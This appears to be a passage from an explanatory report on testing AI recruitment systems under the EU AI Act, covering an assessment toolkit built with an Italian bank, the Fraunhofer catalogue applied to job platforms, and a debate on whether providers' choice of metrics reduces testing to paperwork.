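In November 2026, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues published the most detailed set of questions so far for a hiring system, in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The Italian researchers worked with developers and compliance staff at Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, and six of its employees are co-authors. The paper covers a system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist.

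Their toolkit has 94 checklist items and 488 questions, covering Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act. At 15 minutes a question, one person would need 122 hours, or about three working weeks, to answer them all, before running any tests.

Many of the questions should lead to a test, though. One is which features of an applicant the company assumes will predict job performance. The suggested evidence includes an ablation test, which removes one piece of information to see what changes. For example, the bank could delete career breaks from 300 CVs and score them again. If the average score rose from 61 to 67, the bank would know that the model penalises breaks. Neither the toolkit nor the Act specifies whether six points is too much.

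Punzi and colleagues are most worried about closed models, whose developers keep the code and training data private. The Act entitles a company that builds on such a model to much less documentation than the AI Office can demand. As in New York, the organisation with the legal duty needs information held by a supplier. Under the Act, the two companies are meant to agree on what to share, but the official template terms for such agreements hadn't been published when the group wrote.

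Using a closed model limits some of the bank's tests more than others. The bank can still run the career-break test, which needs only the model's scores. It can also send the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. But it can't easily find out why the scores differ or correct the model itself. It may also have to repeat its tests whenever the developer changes the model, and if the developer doesn't give notice of a change, the bank could be left with a report on a version it no longer uses.

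Nobody has yet tested the toolkit with users on a working recruitment system, though the group lists this as a next step. One question covers compliance with Article 10(5), the sensitive-data permission that the Omnibus replaced in July. A company would have to update any checklist of this size as the law changes.

### Lessons from the Fraunhofer catalogue

Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, published a general catalogue for assessing AI systems before the Act existed. An assessor first describes the system and its setting, then examines six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each area, the assessor sets objectives, chooses criteria, records what the developer has done and reaches an overall judgement.

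*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the catalogue for platforms that match people with jobs. It reports that in earlier applications the catalogue organised the assessments well and exposed missing documents, but required a great deal of documentation. Technical tests in those applications found problems that a review of the documents alone could have missed, such as poor results for particular subgroups. Developers responded by improving their data, adding fairness metrics and changing the system's design.

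For job platforms, the group suggests swapping gendered words in interview transcripts to test whether the software then extracts different skills. The platform would hold an applicant's profile until somebody corrected any serious error, such as an incorrect skill. It would log smaller differences and use them to set fairness limits for its job recommendations.

This is a proposal, and the group doesn't report results from a working platform. Completing the catalogue doesn't certify compliance with the Act. But deciding in advance which results will stop the process is a good idea, and many of the longer checklists omit it.

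### Does the freedom to choose turn testing into paperwork?

The criticism is that a provider who chooses the metric, the data and the pass mark can produce documents showing that almost any system complies. The melanoma example lends this some support, since a company that disliked one result could find another defensible test. The ratio of 53 controls to 13 tests also lends it some support. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that companies may fall back on superficial evaluations that barely address the harm a model could do.

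*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) sorts the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements into those that address a risk of the AI itself, those that require a process and those that require documentation. A signed report is useful if it records a test the system could have failed, but the signature adds very little if the provider chose the pass mark after seeing the results, in breach of Article 9.

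The usual reply is that uniform metrics and thresholds "cannot work" across the Act's many uses, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude. For example, a limit on missed melanomas is useless for software that detects attacks on trucks. The impact ratio that New York applies to hiring would be a poor way to judge a melanoma test, because melanoma is more common in some groups. The researchers also doubt that the coming European standard on accuracy will resolve the problem, because they expect it to describe how to choose and validate metrics but leave the acceptable error rate to providers.

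In New York, a fixed metric did not prevent paperwork. One auditor said the city's switch from the average to the median partway through caused delays and extra work. Another said there was so little guidance on choosing data that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Employers that publish a bad ratio also don't have to do anything about it. Several auditors still wanted a compulsory metric, if it suited the tool's purpose.

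The reply is therefore right to reject a single metric for all uses, but regulators could still set a common minimum for each use. They could require every hiring vendor to report the same four numbers for each group: qualified people accepted, qualified people rejected, unqualified people accepted and unqualified people rejected. An inspector could then calculate accuracy, selection rates and both error rates, whichever metric the vendor preferred. The vendor could still argue that its own metric was the right one, but it couldn't use that choice to hide a gap between groups.

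Reporting four numbers wouldn't settle who counts as qualified, and a vendor could still test on unusually easy applications. Systems that rank people or write text would need more than a simple count. Even so, the reporting would take little extra work, because a vendor that has run a proper test already has the figures.
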